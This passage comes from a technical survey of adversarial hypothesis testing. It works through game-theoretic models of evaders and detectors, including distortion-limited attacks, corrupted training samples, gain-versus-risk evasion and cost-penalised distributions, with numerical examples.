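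These corrections all assume an opponent who does not react to earlier observations. In the 0.3 against 0.6 example they also hold against adaptive opponents, because that example has a least favourable pair. For other sets, the theorem of Brandão and colleagues is of little use for short records. With a margin δ of 0.1 bits and factors like those in the example, their proof bounds the false-alarm probability after n observations only by 400/n, so it takes 8,000 observations to guarantee 5%.

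Evidence also suggests that reacting to earlier observations matters at finite lengths. *Minimax Optimal Sequential Hypothesis Tests for Markov Processes* finds that the hardest distributions for an exact sequential test depend on the earlier data, even if the observations are independent under the nominal model. The opponent in that game wants to prolong the test as well as cause errors, and the best way to do both depends on how close the detector is to a decision. Pan, Li and Tan (2021), in *Asymptotics of Sequential Composite Hypothesis Testing under Probabilistic Constraints*, derive Strassen-type corrections for sequential tests against an unknown but fixed distribution. *Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* leaves the adaptive case to future work, and Managoli and Prabhakaran do the same for finite-time bounds on detectors with limited memory.

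Using exponents also requires assuming that the evader's options stay the same while the detector collects more evidence. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) drops this assumption. The detector watches a randomly moving signal for a drift that begins at an unknown time, and the evader weakens the drift as the detector's limit on false alarms becomes stricter. The classical formulas for detection delay then no longer hold. The evader does the most damage when its drift is inversely proportional to the square root of the average time between false alarms, so if false alarms become a hundred times rarer, the evader should cut its drift to a tenth.

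## Evaders who distort a signal that already exists

The evaders in the last section choose distributions, from which each observation is drawn at random. An evader who removes a camera's traces from a photograph instead starts with the finished picture, so they see the whole signal before deciding what to change.

A simpler version of the example with 1s and 0s applies here. The normal source produces a 1 with probability 0.3, the evader's source produces a 1 with probability 0.6, and all symbols are independent. The evader receives n symbols from its source and may flip a limited fraction of them before the detector sees the result.

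### Attack channels and types

An attack channel A(y|x) gives the probability that the evader turns the sequence x into the sequence y. It must give zero probability to every y whose distortion d(x, y) exceeds nΔ, where Δ is the evader's distortion budget per symbol. In the example, d counts flipped symbols, so a Δ of 0.1 lets the evader flip up to 10% of the symbols. For images, d might be the sum of the squared changes in brightness.

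The type of a sequence is the table of its symbol frequencies. For example, 0110 and 1010 have the same type, because each is half 0s and half 1s. There are 2ⁿ binary sequences of length n, but they have only n + 1 types. Barni and Tondi (2013), in *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data*, allow only detection rules that depend on the type, because they consider the unrestricted game too hard to solve.

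### The source identification game

In the basic game, both players know the normal source P0. The evader alters only its own signals and tries to maximise the miss rate. The detector must keep the false-alarm rate at or below 2^(−λn), so λ is the error exponent it must achieve for false alarms. Its best rule follows from this cap:

1. The probability that the normal source produces a sequence of type P is roughly 2^(−nD(P‖P0)), where D is the relative entropy.
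2. If D(P‖P0) is below λ, an alarm on that type alone would break the cap. Every permitted rule must therefore report "normal" for it.
3. The detector can raise the alarm on all the other types. With K possible symbols there are at most (n + 1)^K types, so together they exceed the cap by at most a power of n, which does not affect the exponent.

The detector should therefore raise the alarm whenever D(P‖P0) is λ or more. Every other permitted rule reports "normal" on all the types that this rule does, and possibly on more, so it misses the evader at least as often whatever the evader does. This rule is thus a dominant strategy and does not depend on the evader's source. In the example with λ = 0.05, the detector reports "normal" if between about 18% and 42% of the symbols are 1s.

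The evader can predict this rule, so it brings the type of its sequence as close to P0 as its budget allows. The result depends only on how many symbols of each kind it changes into each other kind. Barni and Tondi (2014), in *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack*, recognised this as a transport problem, like finding the way to reshape one pile of earth into another with the least work. The least distortion needed is the earth mover's distance, a form of the Wasserstein distance that Xie and colleagues used as a budget.

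Suppose pixels have three brightness levels. The evader's picture has 10% of its pixels at level 1, 30% at level 2 and 60% at level 3, while normal pictures have 60%, 30% and 10%. The evader could use this plan:

| | Becomes level 1 | Becomes level 2 | Becomes level 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 in the original | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Level 2 in the original | 30% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
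| Level 3 in the original | 20% | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Total | 60% | 30% | 10% | 100% |

A greedy method produces this table. The evader fills the lowest target level from the lowest original level, moving to the next target level when one is full and the next original level when one is empty. This plan minimizes total distortion if distortion is any convex function of the change in level. With squared changes, the distortion is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.4 per pixel, whereas moving half the pixels directly from level 3 to level 1 would give 2. If the limit is on the number of altered pixels instead, the direct plan is better, because it alters 50% of them rather than 80%.

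Barni and Tondi also prove that the greedy plan minimises the largest change to any single symbol. That suits image forensics, where an evader may need every pixel to stay close to its original value.

The detector's rule and the evader's reply form an equilibrium only in the limit of long sequences. The exact threshold in the theorem is λ − K log₂(n + 1)/n. With binary symbols and λ = 0.05, this threshold is negative until n reaches about 336, so a detector using it on shorter sequences would always raise the alarm.

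### Which sources the evader can disguise

The indistinguishability region is the set of evader sources for which the detector cannot make both error rates shrink exponentially. To find it, Barni and Tondi let λ approach zero, which means the false-alarm rate must still shrink exponentially but can do so arbitrarily slowly. The range of types the detector treats as normal then shrinks to P0. The region therefore contains every source whose earth mover's distance from P0 is at most Δ. Barni and Tondi call the earth mover's distance between two sources the security margin.

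When the sources are binary and the evader distorts the signal by flipping symbols, the margin is the difference between the two sources' probabilities of producing a 1, which in the example is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. An evader who may flip 30% of the symbols turns half of its 1s into 0s and leaves the 0s unchanged.

If the evader has a smaller budget and may flip only 10% of the symbols, it can reach 30% 1s only when its source happens to produce a sequence with 40% 1s or fewer. The probability of this falls exponentially with the sequence's length, with an exponent of D(0.4‖0.6), or 0.117 bits per symbol.

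| Symbols the evader may flip | Most 1s it can hide | Error exponent for misses (bits) | Extra symbols that halve the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0.265 | About 4 |
| 10% | 40% | 0.117 | About 9 |
| 20% | 50% | 0.029 | About 34 |
| 30% | 60% | 0 | No number is enough |

Random noise does much less harm than an evader with the same budget. If noise flips each symbol with probability 0.3, the share of 1s falls only from 60% to 54%, because the noise also turns 0s into 1s. Even flipping every symbol would leave 40% 1s. A detector that withstands noise may therefore still be easy to evade.

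For numerical signals with a budget on squared error, if the two distributions have the same shape, such as two normal distributions, the margin is the squared difference of their means plus the squared difference of their standard deviations. For N(0,1) and N(2,1) it is 4, the squared error from moving every reading by 2.

### An evader who alters normal signals too

In Tondi and colleagues' game, the evader can also cause false alarms, for example by planting one camera's traces in another camera's picture to frame the first camera's owner. The evader can distort normal signals by up to Δ0 and its own by up to Δ1, and both players can randomise.

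One attack is asymptotically optimal against every detector that uses only types. The evader lists every plan its budget allows, where a plan sets how many symbols of each kind to change into each other kind. It picks one plan uniformly at random and applies it at random positions. It does not need to know the two sources or the detection rule. If the two budgets are equal, it also does not need to know whether the signal is normal.

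The proof compares this attack with any other. Since the symbols are independent, and neither the detector nor the distortion measure depends on their order, the evader can shuffle the sequence, attack it and undo the shuffle without changing the error rates. Averaging the attack over all shuffles also leaves the error rates unchanged. The averaged attack is equally likely to produce any of the sequences that a given plan allows, so only the probabilities it gives to the plans matter. There are at most (n + 1)^(K(K−1)) plans, and the random attack gives each an equal probability, so its miss rate is at least the other attack's miss rate divided by that number. Because the number grows only polynomially with n, dividing by it does not change the error exponent.

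In *Detection Games with a Fully Active Attacker*, Tondi, Barni and Merhav first prove this for an evader who alters only its own signals, then extend the argument to false alarms. In earlier versions of the game, only the detector was known to have a dominant strategy.

The random attack can perform very poorly in practice. Suppose the evader has a sequence of 600 1s and 400 0s and may flip up to 300 symbols. The detector reports "normal" if it counts at most 324 1s, which keeps false alarms below 5%. An evader who knows that normal signals have fewer 1s can change 276 of its own 1s to 0s and always escape. The random attack chooses among 45,451 plans, and only 169 of them lower the count enough, so the evader escapes about 0.4% of the time. For long sequences, this disadvantage no longer affects the error exponent, but it still affects the error rate.

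To stay within its cap even when the evader attacks normal signals, the detector now reports "normal" if the evader could have produced the observed sequence by altering, within the budget Δ0, a sequence that the old rule would accept. This wider acceptance helps the evader even if it never alters a normal signal.

If the distortion measure obeys the triangle inequality, only the sum of the two budgets matters, and the evader can disguise any source within an earth mover's distance of Δ0 + Δ1 from P0. Counting flipped symbols satisfies this condition, so in the example the budgets must add up to at least 0.3 for the disguise to work. For instance, flipping 10% of the normal symbols can raise the share of 1s from 30% to 40%, and flipping 20% of the evader's symbols can lower it from 60% to 40%.

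Squared error does not obey the triangle inequality, so when it measures distortion, the evader gains by altering both the normal readings and its own. Suppose its readings are normal readings shifted by 2. Undoing the shift gives a squared error of 4 per reading, while moving both kinds of reading by 1 to meet in the middle gives a squared error of only 1 for each.

Tondi and colleagues also solve a version without a cap, in which the detector minimises a weighted sum of the two error rates. For each hypothesis, the detector finds the most plausible original that the evader could have turned into the observed sequence, then compares how plausible the two originals are. This rule is not dominant, because the detector chooses it as a best response to the random attack, but the indistinguishability region is the same. If both errors count equally and both budgets are 10%, the detector's threshold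 rises only from 44.7% to 44.9% 1s, but the error exponent falls from 0.069 bits to 0.008.

### What the detector loses by ignoring order

A detector that only counts symbols can miss obvious tampering. Suppose the evader has 1,000 symbols and changes the first 300 ones to zeros. The first half of the sequence then contains no ones, and the second half contains about 60% ones. The overall share of ones is 30%, so the detector reports "normal".

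The order of independent symbols carries no information, but an attack can create patterns in it. Barni and Tondi acknowledge this and so state the restriction to symbol frequencies as an explicit assumption. Tondi and colleagues say they adopt it mainly for simplicity, and that the results extend easily to richer statistics, such as the frequencies of pairs of symbols.

For independent symbols, the restriction makes little difference to which sources the evader can disguise. If the evader may flip slightly more than 30% of the symbols, it can turn each 1 into a 0 with probability ½, which leaves independent symbols with 30% 1s, just like a normal sequence. No test can detect the change, except in the rare cases where the evader runs out of flips. If it may flip less than 30%, counting symbols is enough to make both errors shrink exponentially. A detector that also used the symbols' order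 might make fewer errors, but the 30% boundary would not change.

The restriction is more serious for real photographs, because their neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. An evader can correct the frequencies of brightness levels and still leave unnatural differences between neighbours. A detector that only counts single pixels by brightness cannot detect those differences.

### Learning the normal source from samples

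In practice, the detector may know the normal source only from past signals. In the main game of the 2013 paper, both players see the same training sequence of cn normal symbols, and the detector must respect its cap on false alarms whatever the true source is. Let P be the type of the test sequence, Q the type of the training sequence and U the type of the two joined together. The detector's dominant rule is to raise the alarm when

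h = D(P‖U) + cD(Q‖U)

reaches λ, apart from a correction that vanishes as n grows. The quantity 2^(−nh) is roughly the highest probability that any single source could give to producing both types.

Under this rule, the detector needs stronger evidence than when it knows the source, because the training sequence might itself be unusual. If 30% of the training symbols and 60% of the test symbols are 1s, h is 0.133 bits when the sequences are equally long and 0.249 when the training sequence is ten times as long, compared with 0.277 for a known source. At λ = 0.05 and equal lengths, the detector accepts up to 48% 1s, compared with 42% for a known source, so an evader whose sequence has 60% 1s needs to flip only 12% of its symbols instead of 18%.

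The security margin, however, stays the same. Barni and Tondi prove that the evader still needs a budget equal to the earth mover's distance if the detector can make λ arbitrarily small. Any fixed difference between the two types makes h positive, so the detector can choose a λ below h. The margin also stays the same if the evader has to learn from its own separate samples, provided both training sequences grow in proportion to n. The lack of knowledge makes errors decrease more slowly, but it does not let the evader disguise more distant sources.

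### Corrupted samples

An evader who can tamper with the training data gains much more. In *Adversarial Source Identification Game with Corrupted Training* (Barni and Tondi, 2017), the evader adds fake samples to the training sequence, shuffles it, and later alters its own signal as before. The detector knows the fraction α of fakes but not which samples are fake.

To stay within its cap, the detector has to consider every set of fakes the evader might have added. It removes each possible set in turn, calculates h for the remaining samples, and raises the alarm only if the smallest h exceeds λ. This rule is again dominant.

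Suppose the training sequence has 100 genuine samples, 30 of them ones, and the evader adds 30 fake ones, which make up 23% of the resulting data. The detector sees 60 ones and 70 zeros but cannot tell which samples are fake. If the fakes are ones, 30% of the genuine samples are ones, but if the fakes are zeros, the share is 60%. A test sequence with 60% ones therefore looks normal, and the evader does not have to alter it.

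In general, adding fakes allows the evader to cover a total variation distance of α/(1 − α) without changing its signal, and its distortion budget has to cover the rest. In the binary example, the evader can disguise its source if

Δ + α/(1 − α) ≥ 0.3

With 10% fakes, it needs to flip about 19% of its symbols instead of 30%.

The evader must choose the fakes before it sees the signal it will later have to disguise. Barni and Tondi show that this does not change the indistinguishability region, because the empirical distribution of a long sequence is almost certain to be close to its source's distribution, which the evader knows. In a second version of the game, the evader replaces genuine samples of its choice instead of adding new ones, and so needs fewer fakes and less distortion. Tondi and colleagues left open the case of an evader who corrupts the training data and also alters both kinds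 of test signal.

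## Evaders who weigh gain against the risk of detection

An evader with a distortion budget wants only to pass as normal. Many real evaders also want to take something, and the more they take, the less normal they look. For example, a thief who copies no files from a company's network raises no suspicion but gains nothing. The risk of detection already restrains such an evader, so it needs no distortion budget. The detector can then try to make evasion unprofitable instead of trying to catch as many evaders as possible.

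### When the detector sees what the evader takes

*Discovering Imperfectly Observable Adversarial Actions using Anomaly Detection* (Petrova, Horak and colleagues, 2020) models this contest as a zero-sum game. The evader gains R(x) from action x only if it escapes detection. If the detector raises the alarm on x with probability φ(x), the evader's expected gain is (1 − φ(x))R(x). The detector tries to minimize the evader's best expected gain while keeping false alarms within a set limit.

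Suppose the detector already knew the value of the game, V. No action may then earn the evader more than V, so

(1 − φ(x))R(x) ≤ V

and therefore φ(x) must be at least 1 − V/R(x). Any further alarms would use up the cap without lowering the evader's best gain. The detector's rule is

φ(x) = max(1 − V/R(x), 0)

The detector ignores actions worth V or less. It raises the alarm half the time on an action worth 2V and 90% of the time on one worth 10V.

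Petrova and colleagues find V by bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval containing it. The interval initially runs from zero to the largest gain. The rule's false-alarm rate is Σ p(x)φ(x), where p(x) is the frequency of x among normal users. This rate falls as V rises, so if the midpoint gives too many false alarms, V must be higher, and otherwise it can be lower.

For example, suppose a user can upload 1, 2 or 4 gigabytes in an hour, the evader's gain is the amount it uploads, and the cap on false alarms is 10%.

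| | Gain 1 | Gain 2 | Gain 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of normal users | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Detector's alarm probability | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Evader's expected gain | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Evader's equilibrium probability | 0% | 80% | 20% |

The search starts with V between 0 and 4. V = 2 gives a false-alarm rate of 5%, so V can be lower. V = 1 gives 17.5% and V = 1.5 gives 11.25%, which are both too high. The search converges to V = 1.6, where the false-alarm rate is 0.2 × 20% + 0.6 × 10% = 10%.

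The two strategies form an equilibrium. Against this rule, the evader earns 1.6 by uploading either 2 or 4 and 1 by uploading 1, so it cannot improve on its mixture.

Against this mixture, a detector that never raised the alarm would lose 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4 on average. Using one percentage point of false alarms on gain 2 raises the alarm probability there by 5 points, which reduces the loss by 0.8 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.08. Using it on gain 4 raises the alarm probability there by 10 points, which reduces the loss by 0.2 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.08. Using it on gain 1 does not reduce the loss. The detector can therefore reduce its loss by at most 0.8 with its ten percentage points of false alarms, so it loses at least 1.6.

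An ordinary anomaly detector would use the whole cap on the rarest behaviour, raising the alarm on every upload of 4. The evader would then upload 2 every time and never trigger an alarm. The detector reduces the evader's gain from 2 to 1.6 by randomising.

Raising the cap on false alarms reduces the evader's expected gain most when the cap is low. With no false alarms allowed, the evader always uploads 4 and is never caught. A cap of 5% halves its expected gain to 2, but reducing it to 1 requires a cap of 17.5%.

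The formula applies only if the detector observes the evader's action. A detector that observes only the sum of the evader's upload and a legitimate user's cannot determine the evader's gain, so Petrova and colleagues have to approximate the equilibrium numerically.

### When the evader keeps its gain even if caught

Detection sometimes comes too late to undo the damage. A publisher of fake news earns advertising money before a platform bans it, and a malicious app collects personal data before the app store removes it. Dritsoula and colleagues model such evaders. The evader always receives R(x) and loses a fixed amount c if caught, so its expected payoff is R(x) − cφ(x). The loss c represents the profits the evader would have made from future attacks, and the detector gains c by preventing them. The detector has no cap on false alarms but loses f for each one.

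At equilibrium, every action the evader uses must give it the same payoff, U. The alarm probability on those actions is therefore (R(x) − U)/c, which rises linearly with the gain, R(x). The detector can produce these probabilities by drawing a threshold at random and raising the alarm on any action whose gain is at least that threshold. The probability of each threshold is generally the difference between that gain and the next lower one, divided by c. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the detector loses nothing by using only threshold rules, which reduces the number of deterministic rules to consider from 2^K to K + 1 when there are K possible actions.

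The evader's strategy follows from the detector's willingness to randomise. Let s be the share of users who are evaders, and α(x) the probability that an evader chooses x. Raising the alarm on x saves c each time an evader chose it and costs f each time a normal user did. The detector will randomise only if the two balance:

s α(x) c = (1 − s) p(x) f

So α(x) is a fixed multiple of p(x). Wherever the detector raises the alarm only some of the time, the evader copies the relative frequencies of normal behaviour. It does this only on the more rewarding part of the range and never chooses gains from the rest. The probabilities of the smallest and largest gains it uses may depart from this pattern, because all the probabilities must add up to 100%.

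In the upload example, suppose c is 5, f is 2.5 and one user in five is an evader. The multiple is then 2. The detector sets its threshold at 2 with probability 20% and at 4 with probability 40%, and otherwise raises no alarm. Uploads of 1, 2 and 4 therefore raise an alarm with probabilities of 0%, 20% and 60%, which happen to be the same as before. The evader uploads 1, 2 and 4 with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and earns an expected payoff of 1 from each.

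The evader now chooses 2 twice as often as 4, just as normal users do, because every catch is worth the same to the detector. When the evader lost its gain on being caught, it chose 2 four times as often as 4. Catching a large theft was then worth more to the detector than catching a small one, so the evader had to make large thefts rarer to keep the detector from concentrating on them.

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, in *A Game-Theoretical Approach for Finding Optimal Strategies in an Intruder Classification Game*, study a simpler version with a spy and a spammer. The spy wants to attack a company's file server as often as possible. The spammer mostly attacks the mail server but sometimes attacks the file server. The detector counts attacks on the file server and reports a spy if the count reaches a threshold.

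Pure strategies rarely form an equilibrium in this game. The spy's best response to a known threshold is usually to stay just below it, and the detector's best response is then to lower the threshold to the spy's exact number of hits.

In one of their numerical examples, the spy has seven chances to attack, each hit earns it 1, and detection costs it 15. The detector chooses each threshold from 2 to 7 with probability 1/15, and the other 60% of the time it never reports a spy. By their formulas, the spy attacks twice about 76% of the time and three times about 14% of the time.

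The detector therefore reports only 40% of the spies who attack all seven times. A 40% chance of a penalty of 15 lowers the spy's expected payoff by 6, exactly what it gains by making seven hits instead of one. If the detector reported seven hits more often, the spy would stop making them, and every remaining report of seven hits would be a false alarm.

Dritsoula and colleagues also used their later model to test whether a second sensor is worth adding. The first sensor counts visits to a valuable server. The second records the share of a user's connection attempts that fail, which tends to be high for someone scanning a network for weaknesses. The second sensor helped most while the evader did not know about it. After the evader adapted, the detector still did better than with one sensor, but most of the benefit was gone.

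The model cannot describe a spam filter that blocks a message before anyone reads it, because the spammer gains nothing from a blocked message. Petrova and colleagues' game fits that case better. The model's fixed detection cost also does not suit tax audits, where the fine depends on how much the taxpayer hid.

### Turning the game into a zero-sum one

The game of Dritsoula and colleagues has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game. It is not zero-sum itself, because false alarms hurt the detector without helping the evader. The proof adds the detector's false-alarm cost to the evader's payoff, so that the evader gains exactly what the detector loses. As in the Gaussian game, this does not change the evader's best responses, because the evader cannot affect the false-alarm rate. The detector's payoff is unchanged, so its best responses also stay the same, and the two games have the same equilibria.

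The detector's equilibrium strategy therefore guarantees a limit on its losses. In the upload example, it loses 1 to each evader and another 1 per evader to false alarms. The total never exceeds 2 per evader, however much the evader uploads.

The detector's payoff is also the same at every equilibrium, but the evader's may differ. Suppose a false alarm costs 4.17 instead of 2.5. The evader then uploads 2 with probability 2/3 and 4 with probability 1/3. In one equilibrium, the detector raises an alarm on 20% of uploads of 2 and 60% of uploads of 4. In another, it does so on 0% and 40%. The detector's total cost is 2.67 in both, but the evader earns 1 in the stricter equilibrium and 2 in the more lenient one.

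The damage to the detector can also differ from the evader's gain without changing the equilibria. In this model the detector cannot prevent the damage from the current attack, so the size of the damage does not affect its choice of rule.

### Is the zero-sum assumption too pessimistic?

Dritsoula and colleagues criticise earlier work for assuming that the attacker's aims are exactly opposed to the defender's. They call this assumption overly pessimistic and argue that it leads to poor performance in practice.

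For example, suppose the detector in the first upload game assumes that the evader cares only about escaping, not about how much it takes. Such an evader could copy normal users perfectly, so the detector can do no better within its 10% cap than flag a random tenth of all uploads, which misses 90% of evaders. Against this rule, a thief who does care how much it takes uploads 4 every time and keeps 3.6 on average, more than twice the 1.6 it could get at the true equilibrium.

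The mistake here is in the payoff, which counts how often the evader escapes. The game that gives 1.6 is also zero-sum, but its payoff is how much the evader takes. A guarantee applies only to the quantity that the payoff measures. The rule with alarm probabilities of 0%, 20% and 60% never catches an evader who uploads 1, but that evader gains little.

The problem is harder when the evader's gain differs from the damage to the detector and the detector can prevent that damage. Suppose an upload of 4 does damage of 10 because it includes customer records, while smaller uploads do damage equal to their size. The detector can either design its rule around what the evader wants, or apply the formula above to the damage and assume the worst case. The table gives the average damage.

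| Alarm probabilities for gains of 1, 2 and 4 | If the evader maximises its gain | If the evader maximises the damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, just under 20%, just over 60% | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 0%, 9%, 82% | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The rule in the top row makes an upload of 2 slightly more profitable than an upload of 4, which steers a profit-seeking evader away from the customer records. This works only if the detector announces its rule and has judged the evader's motives correctly. Assuming the worst about those motives raises the detector's loss by 0.2 if the evader wants profit, and lowers it by 2.2 if the evader wants to do harm.

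If neither player can commit to a strategy in advance, the detector gains nothing by knowing the evader's motives. At the equilibrium of this non-zero-sum game, the alarm probabilities are 0%, 20% and 60%, and the evader chooses an upload of 2 ten times as often as an upload of 4. The average damage is 1.8, the same as the pessimistic rule guarantees, but here it depends on the evader playing its equilibrium strategy.

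In that equilibrium, the detector also uses the rule that minimises the evader's gain, even though its own payoff depends on damage. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) proves a similar result for a non-zero-sum game in which an attacker picks a route or stays away. Every equilibrium strategy of the defender is also a saddle-point strategy in a zero-sum game over the attacker's payoff. When the attacker always attacks, the proof reweights the attacker's mixture of routes so that whatever helps the defender against the old mixture hurts an attacker who uses the new one.

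Dritsoula and colleagues defend their strategy by citing the guarantee, which they note holds even against an attacker who runs an automated script not tuned to the target. They add that a defender could first look for attackers who follow a predictable pattern, then use the equilibrium strategy against the rest.

The zero-sum approach is a poor fit when the detector wants to change people's behaviour. *Classification in Equilibrium* (2025) studies a designer classifying people who may comply with a standard, ignore it, or cheat by partly imitating compliance, which is less burdensome than complying. Under the paper's assumptions, the best classifier has either one cutpoint or two. With two, it may reward only people whose signals fall between them, or only those whose signals fall outside.

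### When the cheapest distribution matters more than the hardest

In Yasodharan and Loiseau's game, the evader chooses a distribution q for n independent observations, and its payoff is the probability of a miss minus a cost c(q). Without the cost, the evader would choose the distribution that is hardest to tell from normal, which would then determine the error exponent, as in the theorem of Brandão and colleagues. Yasodharan and Loiseau prove that, under certain conditions, the distribution with the lowest cost determines the exponent instead.

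This happens because the detector catches nearly every evader once the number of observations n is large enough, so a better disguise can add only a tiny amount to the chance of a miss. What the evader gives up for that disguise stays the same as n grows, so it eventually outweighs the benefit.

One of their simulations uses observations that are 0 or 1. In normal data, half of the observations are 1s. The evader can choose any share of 1s from 70% to 80%, and its cost is the distance from 80%, so a share of 70% costs 0.1. The detector's false alarm rate can be at most 10%.

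| | Evader sends 70% 1s | Evader sends 80% 1s |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the evader | 0.1 | 0 |
| Misses after 20 observations | 30% | 6% |
| Misses after 50 observations | 5% | 0.03% |
| Error exponent (bits) | 0.13 | 0.32 |

After 20 observations, the harder distribution gains the evader 24 percentage points and carries a penalty equivalent to 10, so the evader uses it. After 50 observations it gains only 5 points, so the evader goes back to the distribution with the lowest penalty. In the long run, three more observations halve the miss rate against that distribution, compared with eight against the harder one. When Yasodharan and Loiseau made the penalty much smaller, the evader settled on 80% only with far longer records.

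The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The evader's set of distributions includes its boundary and does not include the normal distribution.
- Every symbol has a positive probability under every distribution.
- The cost is continuous, and a single distribution, q*, is cheaper than all the others.
- Every distribution in the set is closer to q* than to the normal distribution p, meaning that D(q‖q*) is smaller than D(q‖p).

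The third assumption rules out the ordinary zero-sum problem, in which every distribution has zero cost. The last assumption, which is the most restrictive, ensures that a detector tuned to catch q* will also catch an evader who switches to another distribution.

In another set of simulations, the evader could choose any share of 1s from 60% to 90%, with the smallest penalty at 90%. The detector now minimised a weighted sum of both errors. A detector that expected 90% would treat any share below about 73% as normal, so an evader could switch to 70% and escape most of the time. Even if the penalty were three times the distance from 90%, it would be only 0.6 for this switch, less than the evader gains by escaping.

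The fourth assumption therefore fails, and the theorem's predicted exponent of 0.16 bits is too high. The simulations gave about 0.05 bits at that cost, 0.03 when the cost was twice the distance, and 0.02 when it was the distance squared. The errors shrank more slowly as the cost of a better disguise fell.

More data can also remove the need to randomise. In an example from Yasodharan and Loiseau, the evader chose a share of 1s from 70% to 90% and was penalised least at 80%. They found no pure equilibrium at 200 observations. The detector's best threshold against 80% was 133 1s, but the evader's best response to that threshold was to switch to 70%. At 250 observations, there appeared to be a pure equilibrium, with the evader at 80% and the threshold at 166. When the penalty was the squared distance from 80%, so that small departures were penalised very little, there was still no pure equilibrium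 at 700 observations, but one appeared at 800.

Yasodharan and Loiseau present their game as one that lacks the convenient properties of zero-sum games. Yet their proof also converts it into a zero-sum game, with the payoff

miss rate + γ × false-alarm rate − c(q)

The false-alarm term does not depend on the evader, and the cost does not depend on the detector, so neither player's best responses change. The resulting guarantee is weaker than one on the error rate alone. The evader can push the weighted error above its equilibrium level by accepting a higher cost, but the increase in error cannot exceed the increase in cost.

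The faster exponent therefore depends on a correct estimate of the evader's costs. If the evader in the first simulation could send 70% 1s at no cost, the detector would miss 5% of evaders after 50 observations instead of the expected 0.03%. The forecast would be wrong, but the detector's rule would still be the best available, because the cap alone fixes the threshold.

### Paying for every distortion

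In *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion*, Hu, Chen and Zhu (2022) penalise the evader for moving a signal's distribution away from the original. The evader minimises the detection rate plus λ times the relative entropy between the new distribution and the original, where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Levy's game is similar, except that it puts a fixed limit on the relative entropy instead of penalising it.

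Against a detector that does not expect evasion, the evader's best plan is simple. It multiplies the probability of every signal that would raise the alarm by e^(−1/λ), and then scales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the detector would have caught a share P of the original signals, it now catches

Pe^(−1/λ) / (Pe^(−1/λ) + 1 − P)

Hu and colleagues applied their model to about 25,000 connection records from a 1998 simulation of a US Air Force network. They used a single feature, whether the log-in succeeded. Log-ins failed in about 97% of the intrusions and 29% of the normal connections. A detector that flags every failed log-in therefore initially catches about 97% of intrusions. Their formula gives the following rates once the evader responds.

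| Price of distortion, λ | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| No evasion | 97% |
| 1 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 79% |
| 0.2 | 16% |
| 0 | 0% |

The false-alarm rate stays at 29% because this evader has no reason to alter normal signals. At a penalty of 0.2, the alarm is more likely to sound for a normal user than for an intruder.

Hu and colleagues then consider a detector that allows for evasion when judging each signal. Their evader sits between the users and the detector, so it can alter normal signals as well as its own. By making the two kinds more alike, it forces the detector to be more cautious about false alarms. The equilibrium they derive divides signals into three groups by their original likelihood ratio. The detector raises the alarm on signals with high ratios and accepts those with low ones. In the middle group, the evader has adjusted the two distributions so that the ratio is constant and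 the detector is indifferent. The highest original ratio in this group is e^(1/λ) times the lowest, which is about 4 times when λ is 0.75 and 148 times when it is 0.2.

Hu and colleagues compare detectors using an equilibrium version of the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. An ordinary ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. In the equilibrium version, the evader adjusts its distortion for each threshold, so the curve shows how well the detector can perform after the evader has responded.

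In the log-in example with λ = 0.2, the detector's curve was highest when there was no evader. With an evader, the detector that expected evasion did better than the one that did not. Over most of the range, it also did better than a robust detector built for the worst distributions within fixed bounds. As the penalty for distortion rose, its curve moved closer to the one without an evader.

In a test with up to 15 observations, every detector approached perfect detection with no false alarms as the number of observations grew. The detector that ignored evasion needed more observations to reach a high detection rate than a detector facing no evader, and the one that expected evasion needed more to eliminate false alarms.

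The robust detector again performs worse in the comparison because it is too pessimistic, preparing for distortions that this evader would not find worthwhile. However, the evasion in the case study was generated by the model. The intruders in the 1998 data were not responding to this detector, so the data cannot be used to measure how much they would really lose through distortion.

The zero-sum argument used for the games of Dritsoula and colleagues and of Yasodharan and Loiseau also does not apply to the detector that expects evasion, because it requires the false-alarm rate to be beyond the evader's control. This evader can change the rate by altering normal signals but gets no direct reward for doing so, so adding the detector's loss from false alarms to the evader's payoff would change the evader's behaviour.

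## Why the evader's best strategy can be out of computational reach

The solutions of the Gaussian game and the vehicle game fit on a few lines. Most detection games have no such solution, and researchers call them "intractable" for three different reasons:

- **No closed form.** No formula in standard functions gives the answer. This is rarely a serious obstacle. For example, the limits at which Huber's test clips the likelihood ratio have no closed form for two bell curves, but a computer finds them almost instantly by bisection.
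- **Too many strategies to list.** This defeats any method that goes through the list, but another method may not need the list.
- **Provably hard.** NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a quick way to solve it would give a quick way to solve every problem in NP, which most researchers believe is impossible.

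The difficulty also depends on whether the evader wants a best response or an equilibrium strategy. A best response only has to beat one known detection rule, while an equilibrium strategy has to hold up against every rule, including rules designed to defeat it. Either can be easier to find. An attacker who steers a vehicle with feedback can beat a known threshold every time by aiming just below it, but Tanaka and colleagues do not know the equilibrium of that game. In the game of Tondi and colleagues, by contrast, choosing a distortion plan at random is asymptotically optimal against every detector that counts symbols, so the evader does not need to know the rule.

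### Too many strategies to list

Suppose the evader receives a sequence of 20 binary symbols and may send a different one. There are 2²⁰ possible sequences, so the evader's attack channel has 2⁴⁰ (about 10¹²) entries, one probability for each pair of received and sent sequences. If the evader may flip at most two symbols, each received sequence has 211 possible outputs, which still leaves about 221 million entries. With 40 symbols and at most four flips, there are about 10¹⁷.

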